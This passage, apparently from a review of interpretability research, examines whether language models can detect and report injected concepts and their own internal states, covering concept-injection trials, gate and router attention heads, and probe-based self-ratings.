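Even when a model reports interventions correctly, it is still unclear what it has detected. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same runs. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they changed only the prompt. These prompts told the model, among other things, that it was obsessed with a concept and must mention that concept in every response.

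They first gave the models only the two answers that Lindsey's models had, injection or no injection. Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in none of the ordinary control trials, 11% of the trials with a real injection, and 49% of the trials with a manipulated prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections more often, but they also labelled manipulated prompts as injections.

The researchers then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B responded as follows:

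| What the experimenters did | Model says "nothing" | Model says "injection" | Model says "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After an injection, the model named the prompt as the cause about as often as it named the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. However, the answers in this table still carry some information, because Llama reported an injection in 40% of real injections but only 17% of manipulated prompts, an AUC of about 0.61. With the wording that the researchers used for their main results, it performed near chance.

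The two may have been hard to tell apart because of where the concept was injected. In the main results for Llama 3.1 70B, the model was most accurate with injections at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best two thirds of the way through. Changing the activations that early is close to changing the input, so later layers may receive much the same thing from an injected concept as from a prompt full of references to it.

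In an earlier test of a related ability, Lindsey gave models a sentence while injecting the representation of an unrelated word into the activations at its tokens. He then asked them either to repeat the sentence or to name a word they were thinking about. All the models did both well above chance, so they did not simply mistake the injected word for part of the text. But they did not have to decide whether a concept came from the prompt or from an experimenter.

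Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests require privileged access by design, unlike the tests that their prompt-only classifiers could solve. They object that a correct report doesn't show that the model can distinguish injections from other irregularities. A model that responds to irregularity in general could report an injection correctly, using information that isn't available from the prompt.

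### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether models that detect an injection can also identify the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in any control trial, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 14%. The figures for Llama were 32% and 13%.

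Even correctly naming the injected concept is weak evidence that the model recognised it. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so the injection may have produced the word directly. If so, wrong guesses should have little to do with the injected concept, as the researchers found. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%.

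Other experiments affected naming more than detection. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen still detected it about as often but named the right concept less often, especially after injections in later layers. When they made the concept word appear earlier in the conversation, naming improved by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong guesses. With injections at layer 35, correct names first appeared after about 43 words, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then work out or guess what it was.

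The controls suggest caution about the detection rates, because part of them may reflect an inclination to say "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, a strong injection led it to say in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection into itself more often than it gave either of these answers.

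Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the content. They injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to choose it from a numbered list. With the best of their 24 prompts, the model's predictions contained 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The model identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases, but never "cats" or "bread". They read these predictions from layer 62 with the logit lens, and the information declined between that layer and the output.

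This result shows that information about the concept can survive after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that it may survive without the model recognising it, because the injection may only make one word on the list more probable than the others. On that reading, the two studies are compatible, because the model's choice from a list can reveal information that someone reading only the prompt would lack, even if the process that detects an injection has no access to the injection's content.

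Detection also seems to depend partly on content. Lindsey's best model recognised abstract concepts such as "justice" and "betrayal" most often, and was much less sensitive to random vectors. A mechanism may respond better to some concepts than to others without passing on which concept it detected.

### A pathway from the change to the report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for the process that produces such reports. They gave each model a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected token or with "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written. The prompt was the same wherever they injected the concept, and guessing among the ten positions would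 be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six sets of labels, and results varied widely between sets. They are also higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test. Random vectors of the same size did not work. Replacing a token with the concept word did not work either, which suggests that the models were not just detecting an odd word in the text.

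An attention module consists of many heads, each of which selects and copies information from earlier tokens. Zou and colleagues identified heads that affect the model's report by copying their outputs between altered and unaltered runs. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model reported a position at all. These heads make up about 3 to 4% of each model's total. When the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from an altered run into an unaltered one, the model reported positions that nobody had altered. Copying in the other direction made it answer "none" more often.

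In a later layer, one or two router heads helped select the position. After an injection, these heads attended more to the token immediately after the altered one. When the researchers redirected that attention to a different candidate, the model most often reported the new position, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. They also combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another, and the model usually reported the position from the router outputs.

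When the researchers restored the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model reported the position less often, even when the router heads still carried the location. Activations can therefore contain information that a report omits. This mechanism may not explain Ferrara's results, because he used different interventions and questions, and nobody has looked for gate heads in his experiments.

The division between gates and routers resembles Lederman and Mahowald's division between detection and identification. However, a router head helps the model report where an injection occurred, while identification means reporting what was injected, which their models had trouble doing.

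### Having access to a state and representing it as a state

Singh and colleagues distinguish privileged access from second-order computation. A first-order representation, such as one of bread, is about the task or the world. A second-order representation, such as "I am thinking about bread" or "my processing is abnormal", is about another representation or process in the model. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order representation.

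Introspection requires more than a later part of the network using the output of an earlier part, because every layer does that. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its representation of the review's sentiment, but we don't call that introspection. Accuracy isn't enough either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. If interventions always make them larger, the rule will be right every time, and more reliable than anyone who reads the prompt. It would have privileged access over that reader without representing its own state as a state. Conversely, a model might have second-order representations that are wrong so often that an outsider could do better.

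Lindsey similarly requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes through an internal route rather than through text the model has already written, and to come from a representation of the state itself. In his example, a model's activations push it to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love", without having registered anything about its own state until that moment. A question about whether it notices an unexpected thought is harder to answer this way, because a push towards "love" is not a push towards "yes". He regards his results as indirect evidence of such a representation and says he has not shown one directly.

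In Zou and colleagues' task, the injection is even less likely to push the model directly toward the correct answer. An injected concept has no natural connection with the label "6", and the correct label for the same concept changes from trial to trial, so something in the network must convert the change in activations into a position. The researchers therefore count anomaly detection as introspective access if the change affects the report through an internal route rather than translating directly into an answer.

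But gate and router heads could still work like the rule about large activations, with a more complicated trigger. According to Singh and colleagues, a signal that represents abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should also use it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt about an answer. They also suggest that the signal should follow the abnormality when researchers separate it from its usual cue. Zou and colleagues provide a little of this evidence, since the failure of random vectors shows that size alone was not the cue. But the same failure counts against a general representation of abnormality, because a random vector is as abnormal as a concept vector.

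### When a probe defines the state

In an injection experiment, researchers know the target fact because they caused it. They don't have this knowledge about states that arise in ordinary conversation, such as how "happy" a model is, if it has such a state at all. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes as the standard for such states, training them for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each probe measures where the activations lie between two extremes, such as those of a model instructed to act sad and one instructed to act happy.

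Each model took part in 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate one of the four states from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect the rest of the conversation. They compared each rating with the probe's average score over the model's previous response and with the probe's score just before the model wrote the number.

The rating was only weakly related to the probe's score from before the question. Averaged over models, a rise of one standard deviation in that score went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. When the score was taken after the question, the rise in the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. Over the ten turns, the average scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the corresponding ratings rose.

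Asking for a rating also shifted the probe's score, typically by about three standard deviations compared with its score after the user's real next message. Some of the rating's disagreement with the earlier score may therefore come from the question. The model computes its rating from activations that already reflect the question, so even a perfect report of those activations could be a poor report of the state before the question.

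However, the scores shifted by the same amount when the model was asked how long the previous response had been. That question probably wouldn't make a model so much happier or sadder. The probe was trained on averages over whole responses, so its scores may be misleading at a single token where the model is about to write a number. The shift could be a change in the state, an error in the probe, or both.

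Martorell and Bianchi also tested their probes by pushing the activations along each probe's direction. A separate model usually judged that the resulting responses expressed the intended state more strongly. The probes also gave higher scores to responses that the models had written under instructions to act happy, interested, focused or impulsive. These checks show that a probe's direction affects how a model writes and reflects the manner it adopts. They do not show that the model's rating is about that direction, or that acting happy on instruction involves the same state as any that might arise in ordinary conversation.

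If the probe defines the target fact, it is right by definition and every disagreement counts as an error in the report. If both are imperfect measures of something else, disagreement cannot show which is at fault. Suppose that a model really has a state of wellbeing, that the probe's score correlates with it at 0.40 and the rating at 0.35, and that their errors are unrelated. The score and the rating will then correlate at

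0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14,

so one will explain about 2% of the variation in the other. That is the average that Martorell and Bianchi found before the question, in the cases with a significant positive relationship. A perfect probe and a rating that correlates with the state at 0.14 would give the same result, as would a perfect rating and a probe that correlates with it at 0.14.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so information along these directions affects the ratings the models give. But ratings were often related more strongly to another state's probe than to the probe for the state being rated. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe much more closely than the wellbeing probe. The model may have confused the two states, or the researchers may have mislabeled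 one of the directions.
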